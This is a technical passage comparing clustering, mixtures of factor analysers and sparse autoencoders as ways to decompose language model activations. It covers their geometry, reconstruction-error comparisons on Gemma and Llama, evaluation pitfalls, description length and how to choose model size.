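*Structured Compressed Sensing* (2011) states that the sum of two signals from a union of subspaces usually lies outside the union. This also applies to a dictionary with a fixed number $k$ of active atoms, since adding two activations that use $k$ atoms each can produce one that needs $2k$. But a dictionary can represent the sum by allowing more active atoms, while a clustering needs new regions.

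*Structuring Sparsity* (Fel, Jacobs and colleagues, 2026) tested this on synthetic data in which every activation was the sum of points from a few low-dimensional shapes. The MFA as published didn't recover the separate shapes. An ordinary TopK SAE also did badly because it split each shape among several atoms. Block-sparse models address this problem.

### Ten yes-or-no attributes

When an activation is a sum of independent attributes, the number of centroids k-means needs to represent it exactly grows exponentially with the number of attributes. Suppose there are ten attributes, each present independently with probability one half, and each one present adds its own vector of length 1, perpendicular to the others. A dictionary needs ten atoms, with five active on average. K-means needs a centroid for every combination, or $2^{10} = 1{,}024$ centroids, for a perfect reconstruction. With 32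 centroids, it could represent five attributes and ignore the other five, which would explain half the variance.

A local model does better than k-means here, because one region with ten loadings spans the whole ten-dimensional space and reconstructs every combination exactly. But a local model with one region is just PCA, and rotating the loadings leaves the region unchanged, so the model can't identify the ten attributes as the natural axes. One region is also no longer enough when there are many more attributes than loadings. If there are 1,000 attributes and any ten can be present, a dictionary needs 1,000 atoms, while k-means needs about $2.6 \times 10^{23}$ centroids. A local model with a separate rank-10 region for every set of ten attributes would need the same impossible number of regions.

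The comparison changes if the attributes aren't independent. Suppose only 30 of the 1,024 combinations occur. Then 30 centroids reconstruct everything, and the list of centroids records which combinations occur. The ten atoms also reconstruct everything, but they could equally well produce the 994 combinations that never occur.

An SAE can also represent these 30 combinations as a choice. For a combination with $m$ attributes, a latent's encoder can add 1 for each of those attributes that is present, subtract 1 for each other attribute that is present, and then subtract $m - 1$. The result is 1 for that combination, and every missing or extra attribute lowers it by 1, so a ReLU sets it to zero for all the others. An SAE with 30 such latents has an L0 of at most 1, whereas one with a latent for each attribute has an L0 equal to the number of attributes present. A sparsity penalty therefore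 favours the 30 combinations over the ten attributes, so training may not lead an SAE to represent the attributes separately, even though it can.

### Points on a circle

Some properties vary continuously, and for these the number of centroids depends on how much error is acceptable. Suppose activations are spread evenly around a circle of radius 1. Then $K$ equally spaced centroids divide the circle into $K$ arcs, each extending an angle $h = \pi/K$ on either side of its midpoint. The mean of the points on an arc lies slightly inside the circle, at radius

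$$r = \frac{1}{2h}\int_{-h}^{h} \cos\varphi \, d\varphi = \frac{\sin(\pi/K)}{\pi/K}.$$

Every point has squared length 1, so the average squared error is $1 - r^2$. The total variance is also 1, so this is also the fraction of variance left unexplained, about 5% for $K = 8$ and 1.3% for $K = 16$. For large $K$, doubling the number of centroids cuts the error to about a quarter of its previous value, and reaching 0.1% takes 58 centroids.

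With signed coefficients, the two atoms (1, 0) and (0, 1) reconstruct the circle exactly. The point at angle $\theta$ has coefficients $\cos\theta$ and $\sin\theta$. But the SAEs described so far have non-negative latents, and Fel and colleagues point out that this restricts combinations of a group of atoms to a cone instead of the full subspace. Here the cone covers only a quarter of the circle. Adding the opposite atoms, (−1, 0) and (0, −1), covers the rest, with at most two latents active at a time.

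An SAE can use two atoms instead of four if the constant offset moves the corner of the cone to (−1, −1). Both latents are then active almost everywhere, including on inputs where the property is absent. Three atoms spaced 120 degrees apart can also reach every point, two at a time, but the SAE's encoder, which is one linear map followed by a ReLU, can't compute the right coefficients.

The table compares these options with local models, in which each region has a centroid and one principal direction.

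| Model | Vectors stored | Unexplained variance |
|---|---|---|
| 8 centroids | 8 | 5.0% |
| 16 centroids | 16 | 1.3% |
| 8 atoms, one active with a free coefficient | 8 | 5.0% |
| 4 regions with one direction each | 8 | 0.8% |
| 8 regions with one direction each | 16 | 0.05% |
| 4 non-negative atoms, up to two active | 4 | 0 |
| 2 signed atoms | 2 | 0 |

Varying a single atom's coefficient hardly helps, because movement along the circle is nearly perpendicular to the atom. A local direction follows the circle's tangent, so it captures most of the variation that the centroid misses.

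Language models seem to contain curved shapes of this kind. Bhalla, Fel and colleagues (2026), in *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?*, found smooth curves and surfaces in Llama-3.1-8B's activations for days of the week, temperatures, colours and years. They distinguish two ways an SAE can represent such a shape. In *capture*, a small fixed group of atoms spans the whole shape, as the four atoms do for the circle. In *tiling*, different atoms cover different parts of it, much as centroids would.

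They first tested SAEs on sums of known shapes, including circles, spheres and helices, in 128 dimensions. A TopK SAE with 512 latents came closest to capture at about $k = 4$. A smaller $k$ broke the shapes into pieces, and a larger $k$ spread each one over many redundant atoms. Then they trained five kinds of SAE on Llama's activations. Reconstructing a shape took far more atoms than the number of dimensions it occupies, so these SAEs hadn't learned the compact solution, though they can represent it. This isn't surprising, since the usual training objective doesn't reward using the same atoms across a whole shape. On the circle, for example, eight atoms with one active at a time have a lower L0 than the exact solution and leave only 5% of the variance unexplained.

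The atoms for years involve both choice and sum. In most of the SAEs, Bhalla and colleagues found some latents that are active for years ending in a particular digit and others that carry information about the decade. Ideally, an SAE could represent any year in a century by choosing one of ten digit atoms and one of ten decade atoms and adding them, while k-means would need 100 centroids to tell all the years apart.

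MFAs also tile a broad concept such as emotion with several regions, and they have no variable that links those regions. Shafran and colleagues used a language model to judge whether 670 regions from their 8,000-region MFAs shared a theme with their three nearest neighbours. Of the 670, 61% shared a theme with at least one neighbour and 20% with all three.

### The regions inside a sparse autoencoder

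The SAE with four atoms divides the plane into quarters. Within any one quarter, it always uses the same two atoms, and its reconstruction is a fixed linear function of the activation. Budd and colleagues show that all the standard SAEs work like this. Each set of latents that can be active together has a *cell*, the part of activation space where exactly those latents are active. Within a cell, the SAE is *affine*, meaning it applies one linear map and adds a constant. An SAE with $d$ latents can have up to $2^d$ cells with ReLU or JumpReLU, and up to $\binom{d}{k}$ with TopK.

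Budd and colleagues prove that the cells of a TopK SAE always form a *$k$th-order power diagram*, which generalizes the partition produced by k-means. K-means assigns each point to its nearest centroid. A *power diagram* does the same after subtracting a weight $\alpha_i$ from the squared distance to centroid $i$, so a centroid with a larger weight has a larger cell. A $k$th-order power diagram has a cell for each set of $k$ centroids, containing the points for which those $k$ have the smallest adjusted distances.

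To see why, let $w_i$ be the encoder weights of latent $i$ and $\beta_i$ its bias, with the SAE's constant offset folded in. Use $w_i$ as the centroid and set $\alpha_i = 2\beta_i + \lVert w_i \rVert^2$. The adjusted distance is then

$$\lVert x - w_i \rVert^2 - \alpha_i = \lVert x \rVert^2 - 2\,(w_i \cdot x + \beta_i).$$

Since $\lVert x \rVert^2$ is the same for every latent, the latents with the $k$ largest encoder outputs are those with the $k$ smallest adjusted distances. Conversely, for any $k$th-order power diagram, some TopK encoder has exactly the same cells.

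An SAE with 16,384 latents, 64 of them active, has more than $10^{180}$ possible sets of active latents. This count overstates the SAE's flexibility, because many sets never occur and all cells share the same 16,384 atoms. With the four atoms for the circle and $k = 2$, there are six pairs, but opposite atoms never have the two largest latents, which leaves four cells. Training on 8 billion activations can reach at most 8 billion cells.

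The sharing also restricts where the cells can be. When the cells are described as an ordinary power diagram, each cell's centroid is the average of its $k$ encoder rows. With four latents and $k = 2$, the six averages always form three pairs with the same midpoint. The five corners of a regular pentagon and its centre can't be paired in this way, so no TopK SAE with four latents and $k = 2$ can have as its cells the regions nearest to each of these six points. The corners of a regular hexagon are the pairwise averages of the vectors $(1, \sqrt{3})$, $(1, -\sqrt{3})$, $(0, 0)$ and $(-2, 0)$, so Budd and colleagues are mistaken in giving them as an example of an impossible arrangement. Their general claim, that TopK SAEs can't produce some power diagrams, still holds.

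Whether the reconstruction changes smoothly at a boundary depends on the activation rule. A ReLU latent falls gradually to zero as the activation approaches the edge of its cell, so the reconstruction changes smoothly. With TopK and JumpReLU, a latent can drop to zero from well above it, so a tiny change in the activation can make the reconstruction jump. A k-means reconstruction also jumps between clusters, while an MFA's soft responsibilities smooth the transition.

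### What sharing atoms costs

Sharing atoms has a cost in accuracy, which Budd and colleagues identify by asking what the best possible model would be if each cell could have its own affine map. They fix a partition of activation space and charge a penalty $\lambda$ for every coefficient used. The best model then reconstructs each activation as its cell's mean plus its coordinates along the cell's leading principal components:

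$$\hat{x} = \bar{x}_i + \sum_{\ell=1}^{K_i} \left(\xi_\ell^i \cdot (x - \bar{x}_i)\right) \xi_\ell^i.$$

Here $\bar{x}_i$ is the mean of cell $i$, and $\xi_1^i, \dots, \xi_{K_i}^i$ are its first $K_i$ principal directions.

The proof uses the standard result that no affine map of the same rank has a smaller squared error on the same points than PCA. The penalty then sets the number of directions, because adding a direction reduces the average squared error by the variance along it but increases the penalty by $\lambda$. A direction therefore improves the model only if its variance is larger than $\lambda$. For example, if the variances in a cell are 5, 2 and 0.3, and $\lambda$ is 1, the best model keeps two directions. An MFA resembles this model, but it has soft boundaries, an explicit noise term and, in the versions that Shafran and colleagues trained, the same rank everywhere.

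The theorem applies to an SAE's own cells. A TopK SAE uses $k$ atoms in each cell, so replacing its map there with the cell's mean and $k$ principal components can't increase the error on the activations used to compute them. But the coefficients then no longer have a shared meaning across cells. Budd and colleagues note that the third coordinate in one region has no semantic relation to the third coordinate in another. An SAE uses the same atom for Korean text whether the text is a recipe or a contract, and loses some accuracy by sharing atoms this way.

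They illustrate the trade-off with a small experiment comparing k-means, TopK SAEs, and k-means with one principal direction added to each cluster, on 100 two-dimensional points drawn from three clusters. The SAEs' error was consistently smaller than that of k-means and larger than that of k-means with local directions. This agrees with the theory but barely tests it, because the theorem compares models on the same partition, whereas here the local model used the k-means cells and the SAEs had their own partitions. Two dimensions are also too few to test the sparse combinations that dictionaries are supposed to be good at.

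The theorem holds the partition fixed and sets no limit on the number of parameters, so it doesn't imply that a local model beats an SAE of equal size. Giving every possible cell of a large SAE its own mean and directions would take far more memory than any computer has. It would also be pointless, because a cell that contains a single training activation has that activation as its mean, so the model would reach zero error only by memorising the data.

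Which kind of model does better with the same number of stored vectors depends on the data. An SAE with 1,000 atoms exactly reconstructs the data with 1,000 attributes, ten present at a time. A local model with around 90 regions of rank 10 stores about as many vectors but leaves most of the variance unexplained, wherever its boundaries are. If the data instead form 100 clusters, each with ten directions of variation that no other cluster shares, a local model needs 1,100 vectors. A dictionary gains nothing from sharing atoms between these clusters, and because its latents can't be negative, it may need two atoms for every direction, or about 2,100 in all. Only measurements on real activations can show which case is closer to a language model.

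### What each activation rule assumes

Hindupur, Lubana and colleagues (2025), in *Projecting Assumptions*, argue that the choice of activation rule also limits what an SAE can find. A latent's *receptive field* is the set of activations on which it is active. For a latent to stand for exactly one concept, its receptive field has to contain that concept's activations and no others. The activation rule determines which shapes receptive fields can take, so choosing a rule means assuming something about how the network arranges its concepts.

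A ReLU or JumpReLU latent is active when a weighted sum of the activation's numbers exceeds a threshold, so its receptive field is everything on one side of a flat boundary. Suppose three concepts are at (1, 0), (2, 0) and (3, 0), the same direction at three strengths. Any latent that is active on the middle concept is also active on at least one of the other two. Two latents can identify the middle concept together if one is active when the first coordinate is above 1.5 and the other when it is above 2.5, because only the first latent is then active on the middle concept. K-means can represent each concept with its own centroid.

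With TopK, whether a latent is active depends on all the other latents, which makes its receptive field more flexible. Hindupur and colleagues describe it as a union of high-dimensional pyramids. TopK suits concepts that differ in direction from the origin, but it still has trouble with concepts that share a direction and differ only in strength. Using a fixed $k$ also assumes that all concepts have the same number of dimensions, an assumption that ReLU and JumpReLU avoid.

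| Rule | Concepts must be separable by | Number of active latents |
|---|---|---|
| ReLU, JumpReLU | A flat boundary | Can vary between concepts |
| TopK | Angle | The same for every concept |
| SpaDE | Distance | Can vary between concepts |

Hindupur and colleagues designed an alternative called SpaDE. Each latent has a *prototype*, a point in activation space, and the encoder computes the activation's squared distance to every prototype. It multiplies these distances by a negative constant and applies *sparsemax*, which finds the closest list of non-negative numbers that add up to 1. Only the prototypes nearest the activation get nonzero values. For example, if the constant is −1 and the squared distances are 0, 0.4 and 3, the latent values are 0.7, 0.3 and 0.

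An experiment tested the argument about boundaries using two-dimensional clusters at different distances from the origin, with each cluster treated as a concept. Individual latents were scored by F1, which combines the share of a latent's activations that belong to the concept with the share of the concept's points that activate the latent. ReLU and JumpReLU latents reached the maximum of 1 on a cluster that a flat boundary could separate, but no more than 0.5 on one that it couldn't. TopK did rather poorly on both clusters, and SpaDE scored 1 on both.

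Another test used five clusters in a 128-dimensional space, with intrinsic dimensions of 6, 14, 30, 62 and 126. TopK explained 80% of a cluster's variance only when $k$ was larger than the cluster's intrinsic dimension. The other SAEs, including SpaDE, used more latents for clusters with higher intrinsic dimensions, and their errors stayed low for nearly all the clusters.

The argument also applies beyond synthetic data. Hindupur and colleagues trained SAEs on a small transformer that had learned an artificial grammar, treating parts of speech as the concepts. ReLU and JumpReLU SAEs again scored lower, and SpaDE's best latents had perfect scores. On images from ten classes, SpaDE's latents matched individual classes better than those of the other SAEs. In Llama-3.1-8B, Bhalla and colleagues coloured the space around the days of the week by the most active latent. TopK SAEs divided the space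 by angle, and SAEs with an L1 penalty divided it with flat boundaries.

But these tests favour models that represent a choice among alternatives, because Hindupur and colleagues studied only mutually exclusive concepts, where the presence of one rules out the others, as they acknowledge. Their argument about receptive fields still applies when concepts overlap, but SpaDE may not do as well. SpaDE's latent values add up to 1, as an MFA's responsibilities do, so its reconstruction is a weighted average of atoms plus a constant. If one atom reproduces property A at full strength and another reproduces property B, no weights that add up to 1 can produce both at full strength.

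## Comparing reconstruction on equal terms

Researchers can test whether clustering or dictionary learning better suits a layer by fitting both and comparing how well each reconstructs the layer's activations. The result depends on how they compute the score, which activations they include, and how much each model is allowed to store and use.

### Scoring every model in the same way

Researchers use more than one formula for explained variance. The one given earlier divides the squared error by the total squared deviation from the mean. *Llama Scope* (He, Shu and colleagues, 2024), which presents 256 SAEs for Llama-3.1-8B, divides by the squared length of the activation instead. Suppose the mean activation accounts for 80% of the average squared length. A model that explains half the variance scores 50% with the first formula and 90% with the second. Always predicting the mean scores 0% with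 the first and 80% with the second.

Explained variance also depends on whether errors are pooled across dimensions before dividing by the variance. Suppose one dimension has a variance of 99 and a squared error of 0.99, and another has a variance of 1 and a squared error of 0.5. Pooling them gives an explained variance of 98.5%, because the first dimension has nearly all the variance. Scoring each dimension separately and averaging gives 74.5%. Both scores are valid, but comparing one model's pooled score with another's average is meaningless.

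Unnormalized squared errors are comparable only when the activations are on the same scale, so if an SAE was trained on rescaled activations, the rescaling has to be undone before comparing errors. All the models should also be evaluated on the same tokens, because a few very large activations at the start of each text can account for much of the total squared error.

Finally, every model should be tested on activations it was not fitted to. A centroid that averages $n$ vectors of pure noise explains $1/n$ of their variance, but none of the variance in new noise. With 16,384 centroids fitted to 100,000 activations, $n$ is about six, so k-means could appear to explain at least 16% of the variance in data with no structure.

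### Two informal tests on small models

Stefan Heimersheim, an interpretability researcher, compared k-means with SAEs on Pythia-70M, a small language model whose activations contain 512 numbers. He took existing scores for SAEs with about 4,000 and 16,000 latents at two layers, then fitted k-means with the same numbers of centroids to samples of 100,000 and 1 million activations. K-means explained 72–87% of the variance, about as much as the basic SAEs, while better SAEs often explained 90% or more.

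Heimersheim's first results were more favourable to k-means, with clustering explaining up to 90% of the variance, which only SAEs with more than 100 active latents matched. Josh Engels couldn't reproduce this. His own clustering of Pythia activations explained 60%, or 72% when he computed the score with Heimersheim's code. Engels noticed that the code didn't subtract the mean when calculating the variance. Heimersheim fixed this and found that it made little difference. Most of the error came from using a different definition of explained variance, and the corrected results use the same definition for every model.

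Engels also tried GPT-2, where k-means with 3,072 centroids explained about 87% of the variance and an SAE with 32 active latents explained about 95%. In an earlier attempt, a TopK SAE needed only four active latents to do about as well as k-means.

These results come from forum posts and have not been peer reviewed. Heimersheim described his as a weekend experiment, and Engels told readers to treat his with caution. Heimersheim also suspected that the Pythia SAEs were weak. Another participant asked whether k-means had made several passes through the data while the SAEs had made only one, which would have given k-means an unfair advantage.

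Even so, k-means comes strikingly close to the SAE with one active part and no coefficients. The gap looks larger in unexplained variance, which on GPT-2 was 13% for k-means and 5% for the SAE. Heimersheim didn't treat his result as evidence for or against SAEs, because the clustering and SAE scores fell roughly along a straight line on a logarithmic plot.

The result may not hold for larger models. One commenter suggested that small models mostly have features tied to individual tokens, so a single cluster per activation suits them, whereas an activation in a larger model may belong to several clusters at once.

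### What a high score proves

Heimersheim also tried k-means on random data and got similar scores of 70–85%, but he warned that he hadn't checked the code. If these scores are right, a high score is weak evidence that activations form clusters. We can use information theory to work out what kind of random data would allow such a score.

Suppose each of an activation's $d$ coordinates is an independent Gaussian variable with variance $\sigma^2$. Rate-distortion theory, the branch of information theory that deals with approximate descriptions, says that describing one coordinate with an average squared error of $D$ takes at least $\frac{1}{2}\log_2(\sigma^2/D)$ bits. Choosing one of $K$ centroids provides at most $\log_2 K$ bits for all $d$ coordinates. Therefore

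$$\frac{d}{2}\log_2\frac{\sigma^2}{D} \le \log_2 K, \qquad \text{so} \qquad 1 - \frac{D}{\sigma^2} \le 1 - K^{-2/d}.$$

Choosing one of 16,384 centroids gives 14 bits of information. Spread over 512 dimensions, 14 bits can explain at most 3.7% of the variance, however well the centroids are placed. Explaining 80% would take about $10^{179}$ centroids. A score of 70–85% on data of this kind would suggest a bug, or that the method was tested on its training data with almost as many centroids as points.

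Real activations don't spread their variance equally over all dimensions, and this can raise the bound considerably. If all the variance is spread equally over just 15 dimensions, the same bound rises to 73%, and with 10 dimensions it rises to 86%. If, more extremely, one Gaussian direction has 80% of the variance, eight well-placed centroids along that direction explain about 77% of the total, even though the data has no clusters and k-means has only cut one long, smooth cloud into eight pieces.

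A high k-means score therefore doesn't prove that the activations form clusters, since a smooth cloud with most of its variance in a few directions would also score high. To tell the two apart, one could generate Gaussian data with the same mean and covariance as the activations, fit k-means to it with the same number of centroids, and compare the scores on held-out data. Only the difference between the scores would be evidence of structure beyond the covariance.

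SAE scores need similar caution. In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and Dontsov (2026) trained four kinds of SAE on synthetic data with known features. Three explained around 71% of the variance but recovered only 7–9% of the features. A dictionary can span the directions where most of the variance lies even if its atoms don't match the true features.

Another useful baseline is an SAE whose atoms are frozen instead of learned. *Decomposing Earth Embeddings with Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) tests this baseline on AlphaEarth and Tessera, two sets of embeddings that represent satellite observations as vectors. On AlphaEarth, with 16 active latents, the frozen dictionary explained 78% of the variance and the trained one explained 97.3%. On Tessera, the frozen dictionary explained 53%, about as much as PCA, and the trained one explained 91.6%. Training clearly improved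 reconstruction in both cases, but the trained SAE's score alone wouldn't show by how much.

### Errors on Gemma and Llama

Shafran and colleagues made the most direct comparison of all three kinds of model. They measured the reconstruction error of the 12 MFAs described earlier, k-means models with the same numbers of regions, and published SAEs for the same layers, all on 10 million activations from Wikipedia text. The Gemma SAEs came from Gemma Scope and had about 65,000 latents, and the Llama SAEs came from Llama Scope. The table gives the mean squared error per coordinate.

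| Model and layer | SAE | MFA, 1K | K-means, 1K | MFA, 8K | K-means, 8K | MFA, 32K | K-means, 32K |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-2B, layer 6 | 0.592 | 1.098 | 1.530 | 0.896 | 1.265 | 0.800 | 1.104 |
| Gemma-2-2B, layer 18 | 4.595 | 5.430 | 7.629 | 4.678 | 6.622 | 4.477 | 5.966 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, layer 8 | 0.023 | 0.005 | 0.007 | 0.004 | 0.006 | 0.004 | 0.005 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, layer 22 | 0.038 | 0.064 | 0.086 | 0.051 | 0.074 | 0.045 | 0.066 |

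The errors are in raw units, so they can only be compared within a row. Converting them into explained variance would require the total variance of each layer, which the table doesn't give.

The local directions reduce the error. At every size, k-means has 1.3 to 1.5 times the error of the MFA with the same number of regions. The errors also fall as regions are added, though going from 8,000 to 32,000 regions helps less than going from 1,000 to 8,000.

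SAEs have lower error than MFAs in eight of the 12 comparisons. Shafran and colleagues write that SAEs have lower error in all settings, and attribute this to an SAE's freedom to combine atoms, but their table shows exceptions. At Gemma's layer 18, the largest MFA has an error of 4.477, slightly below the SAE's 4.595. At Llama's layer 8, every MFA and every k-means model has lower error than the SAE, and even 1,000 centroids give less than a third of the SAE's error.

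The row for Llama's layer 8 is suspicious. If the total variance per coordinate at that layer is below 0.023, the SAE does worse than always predicting the mean. If the variance is higher, 1,000 centroids explain about 70% of it or more. Sampling noise can't be responsible, because the reported standard errors are below 0.0001.

Outliers are one possible cause. He et al. put a special marker at the start of each document but left its activations out of the SAEs' training data. Nothing comes before this marker, so it produces the same activation every time, and a single centroid can reproduce that activation exactly. An SAE that never trained on that activation might reconstruct it very badly.

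The SAE's squared error is 0.019 per coordinate higher than that of the largest MFA, or about 78 over all 4,096 of Llama's coordinates. If the test texts were 128 tokens long, an error vector of length roughly 100 on the marker alone could account for this difference. The average squared error of the largest k-means model corresponds to a length of about 4.5. Transformers can produce outliers large enough to cause an error of length 100, so the explanation is plausible. It would also fit the more ordinary row for layer 22, where the same extra error would make up half of the SAE's total and still leave the SAE ahead.

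Another possibility is a mistake in scaling. He et al. rescaled the activations for training, then adjusted the SAEs' weights to work on the original scale. Feeding an SAE activations at the wrong scale would make its thresholds too high or too low. But the two Llama SAEs come from the same collection, so a general scaling mistake should probably have affected layer 22 as well.

At Llama's layer 8, the SAE's error is more than five times that of the largest MFA. A difference between the training and test texts seems too weak to explain this gap. When He and colleagues tested their SAEs on documents eight times as long as the training texts, the error near the end of the documents was only 12% higher than on training data.

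None of these explanations is established. Rescoring the same models without the start marker would test the first one. The narrow result at Gemma's layer 18 needs the same check, because Lieberum and colleagues also left out special tokens when they trained Gemma Scope.

The MFAs also have a disadvantage, because they are trained to maximise the likelihood of the activations, while the SAEs are trained with a direct penalty on squared error. As the earlier four-point example showed, an MFA treats part of each offset as noise, which shrinks its reconstruction towards the centroid. Projecting each offset onto the region's loadings would give a lower squared error with the same stored vectors.

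### Matching the budgets

Even if all these error values are correct, the models differ greatly in what they store and in how much they use to describe each activation. The table compares typical models, including an SAE with 70 active latents.

| Model | Component vectors stored | Coefficients per activation | Bits to name the active parts |
|---|---|---|---|
| K-means, 32,000 centroids | 32,000 | 0 | 15 |
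| MFA, 32,000 regions of rank 10 | 352,000 | 10 | 15 |
| SAE, 65,536 latents | 65,536 | 70 | 790 |
| PCA, 70 directions | 70 | 70 | 0 |

The last column gives the number of bits needed to specify which parts are used. Specifying one of 32,000 regions takes $\log_2 32{,}000$, or about 15 bits. Specifying one of the $\binom{65{,}536}{70}$ possible sets of 70 latents out of 65,536 takes about 790 bits. PCA always uses the same directions, so specifying them takes 0 bits.

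The largest MFA stores more than five times as many vectors as the Gemma SAE, so its slightly lower error at layer 18 doesn't show that it reconstructs better at equal storage. The MFA with 8,000 regions is closer in size, with 88,000 vectors. Its error is 2% higher than the SAE's at layer 18 and 51% higher at layer 6. However, these size comparisons count only the SAE's atoms. The SAE also stores an encoder row for each latent, which brings its total to about 131,000 vectors, more than the smaller MFA stores. An MFA has no separate encoder to count because it computes its coordinates from its loadings and noise variances.

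Matching the number of stored vectors still leaves the number of coefficients unequal, and Shafran and colleagues don't report the SAEs' L0 with these errors. This is a serious omission for Gemma, because Lieberum and colleagues released several SAEs of each width at different levels of sparsity. The Llama Scope SAEs have about 50 active latents, but they come in two widths, and it isn't clear which one the error table uses.

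A fairer test would match both the number of stored vectors and the number of coefficients used for each activation. An MFA with 923 regions of rank 70 would store about as many vectors as a 65,536-latent SAE has atoms, and use 70 coefficients for each activation. The SAE's only remaining advantage would be its freedom to combine atoms. All 12 MFAs in the comparison have rank 10, so we can't tell from them how this test would turn out.

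In the same table, an MFA with 1,000 regions stores 11,000 vectors, about a third as many as k-means with 32,000 centroids. The MFA's error is lower at both Gemma layers and at Llama's layer 22, and the two methods are tied at Llama's layer 8 after rounding. Storing a few local directions is therefore more efficient than storing many extra centroids, if ten coefficients per activation are acceptable.

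Many papers match only L0, which can favour wider dictionaries. He and colleagues found that their wider SAEs reconstructed activations better than their narrower ones at the same L0. But choosing 50 latents from 131,072 describes each activation in more detail than choosing 50 from 32,768, with the same number of coefficients. The effect of width also varies with the data. In *Decomposing Earth Embeddings with Sparse Autoencoders*, increasing the number of latents from 512 to 2,048, with 16 active, changed the explained variance by less than 0.01.

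### Description length as a common scale

Description length measures all of these quantities in bits. In *Interpretability as Compression*, Ayonrinde, Pearce and Sharkey (2024) imagine sending activations to a friend who must rebuild them to within an agreed error. The sender transmits the decoder once, then a code for each activation. The description length is the total number of bits sent, and the best model reaches the agreed error with the fewest bits.

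For an SAE with $D$ latents, $L_0$ of them active, and $B$ bits for each coefficient, the length of one activation's code is at most about

$$L_0\,(B + \log_2 D).$$

The first term is the number of bits needed to encode the size of each coefficient, and the second is the number needed to identify its latent. Ayonrinde and colleagues apply this to a GPT-2 SAE with 25,000 latents, 65 of them active. At 7 bits per coefficient, each activation takes about 1,405 bits, compared with 5,376 bits to send its 768 numbers directly at the same precision. They acknowledge that the comparison isn't quite fair, because the SAE explains only 93% of the variance.

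They also consider an extreme dictionary with a separate atom for every possible sequence of 128 tokens, one active at a time, and calculate a code length of 13,993 bits. This appears to be a mistake. Identifying a sequence takes 1,999 bits and the coefficient takes 7, and they multiply these numbers where the formula adds them. The correct total is about 2,006 bits. That is still longer than the SAE's code, so their conclusion that extreme sparsity is inefficient still holds, but the extreme dictionary takes fewer bits than sending the raw numbers.

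The comparison must also count the bits needed to store the decoder. A dictionary that memorises 8 billion activations needs only 33 bits to identify each one, but its decoder contains every activation in full, so nothing has been compressed. For more reasonable models, the decoder adds fewer bits per activation as the number of activations grows. The GPT-2 SAE's 25,000 atoms take about 154 million bits at 8 bits per number, which adds 154 bits per activation for a dataset of a million activations, but only 1.5 bits for 100 million.

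The same calculation works for clustering and local models:

- K-means with 32,000 centroids takes 15 bits per activation.
- An MFA with 32,000 regions takes 15 bits for the region plus 80 for its ten coordinates, allowing an extra bit each for the sign. The total is 95 bits, assuming one region has nearly all the responsibility.
- An SAE with 70 of 65,536 latents active takes 790 bits to name them and 490 for their values, a total of 1,280 bits.

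These totals are only comparable when the errors are about equal. At Gemma's layer 18, the errors of the largest MFA and the SAE differ by less than 3%. If that SAE has about 70 active latents, the MFA describes each activation with less than a tenth as many bits. The MFA's decoder is larger by about 286,000 vectors of 2,304 numbers each, but its shorter codes offset this after about 4.5 million activations. At layer 6, the SAE has much lower error than any of the MFAs, so the totals don't show which method is more efficient. A fair comparison there would require a larger MFA or a sparser SAE, with matching error.

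Description length and L0 can also rank dictionaries differently. Suppose properties A and B are each present in 10% of activations, independently of each other. One SAE has a latent for each property. Another has three latents, for A alone, B alone and both together. The second has the lower average L0, 0.19 compared with 0.20, and its average L0 would be lower at any frequencies, as long as the properties sometimes occur together.

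We can count the bits needed to specify which latents are active by adding up the entropy of each latent. A latent that is active with probability $p$ needs $-p\log_2 p - (1-p)\log_2(1-p)$ bits. The two-latent code needs 0.938 bits per activation and the three-latent code needs 0.954, so keeping the properties separate gives a shorter description. If they occur together in 9% of activations instead of 1%, the three-latent code needs only 0.598 bits, and giving the combination its own latent gives the shorter description. Ayonrinde and colleagues use description length to distinguish useful combinations from those that an SAE learns only because they lower L0.

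One experiment compared the description lengths of SAEs on images of handwritten digits. The SAEs had different widths and sparsity but the same reconstruction error. An intermediate SAE gave the shortest description, and its atoms looked like pen strokes that could appear in several digits. The sparser SAEs had atoms resembling whole digits and needed many bits to specify which atoms were used. The denser SAEs had small fragments as atoms, and most of their bits encoded coefficients. It is encouraging that the shortest description also had recognisable, reusable parts, but digits are much simpler than language model activations.

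A short description can still be hard to understand, as a compressed file is. Ayonrinde and colleagues therefore add a second requirement, *independent additivity*, which means that a person should be able to understand each part separately and then combine the explanations. An ordinary SAE's decoder meets this requirement because each atom adds the same vector wherever it is active. They also allow parts arranged in a tree, where a part can be active only if its parent is, which may shorten the code further.

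An MFA matches the tree arrangement, with each centroid as a parent and its loadings as children. Its code is short, at 95 bits, but coordinates have no shared meaning across regions, so a reader has 32,000 separate sets of loadings to interpret.

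## Choosing the number of components

The comparisons so far have taken the number of components as given. We can't choose it by reconstruction error alone, because a larger model can almost always reach a lower error. The choice should also depend on whether each increase in size improves the model enough to justify storing and interpreting the extra components.

### Error per doubling

Shafran and colleagues report diminishing returns for their MFAs, because the error falls more between 1,000 and 8,000 regions than between 8,000 and 32,000. But going from 1,000 to 8,000 takes three doublings, and going from 8,000 to 32,000 takes only two. A fairer measure is the average fall per doubling. If the error goes from $E_1$ to $E_2$ as the number of components goes from $K_1$ to $K_2$, this is

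$$1 - \left(\frac{E_2}{E_1}\right)^{1/\log_2(K_2/K_1)}.$$

At layer 6 of Gemma-2-2B, for example, the MFA's error falls from 1.098 to 0.896 over three doublings. The ratio is 0.816 and its cube root is 0.934, so each doubling cuts the error by about 6.6% on average. The table gives the results of the same calculation for the other published errors.

| Model and layer | Method | Fall per doubling, 1K to 8K | Fall per doubling, 8K to 32K |
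|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-2B, layer 6 | MFA | 6.6% | 5.5% |
| Gemma-2-2B, layer 6 | K-means | 6.1% | 6.6% |
| Gemma-2-2B, layer 18 | MFA | 4.8% | 2.2% |
| Gemma-2-2B, layer 18 | K-means | 4.6% | 5.1% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, layer 22 | MFA | 7.3% | 6.1% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, layer 22 | K-means | 4.9% | 5.6% |

The published errors are rounded, so the Llama values are uncertain by up to about one percentage point. The errors for Llama's layer 8 are given to only one significant digit, too few for this calculation.

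Adding components to the MFA yields clearly diminishing returns at Gemma's layer 18. The slowdown is slight at the other two layers, and k-means shows none. One possible reason for the difference is that k-means has more room to improve, since its errors are still well above the MFA's. The largest MFAs also had the least data per region, which may have limited their gains.

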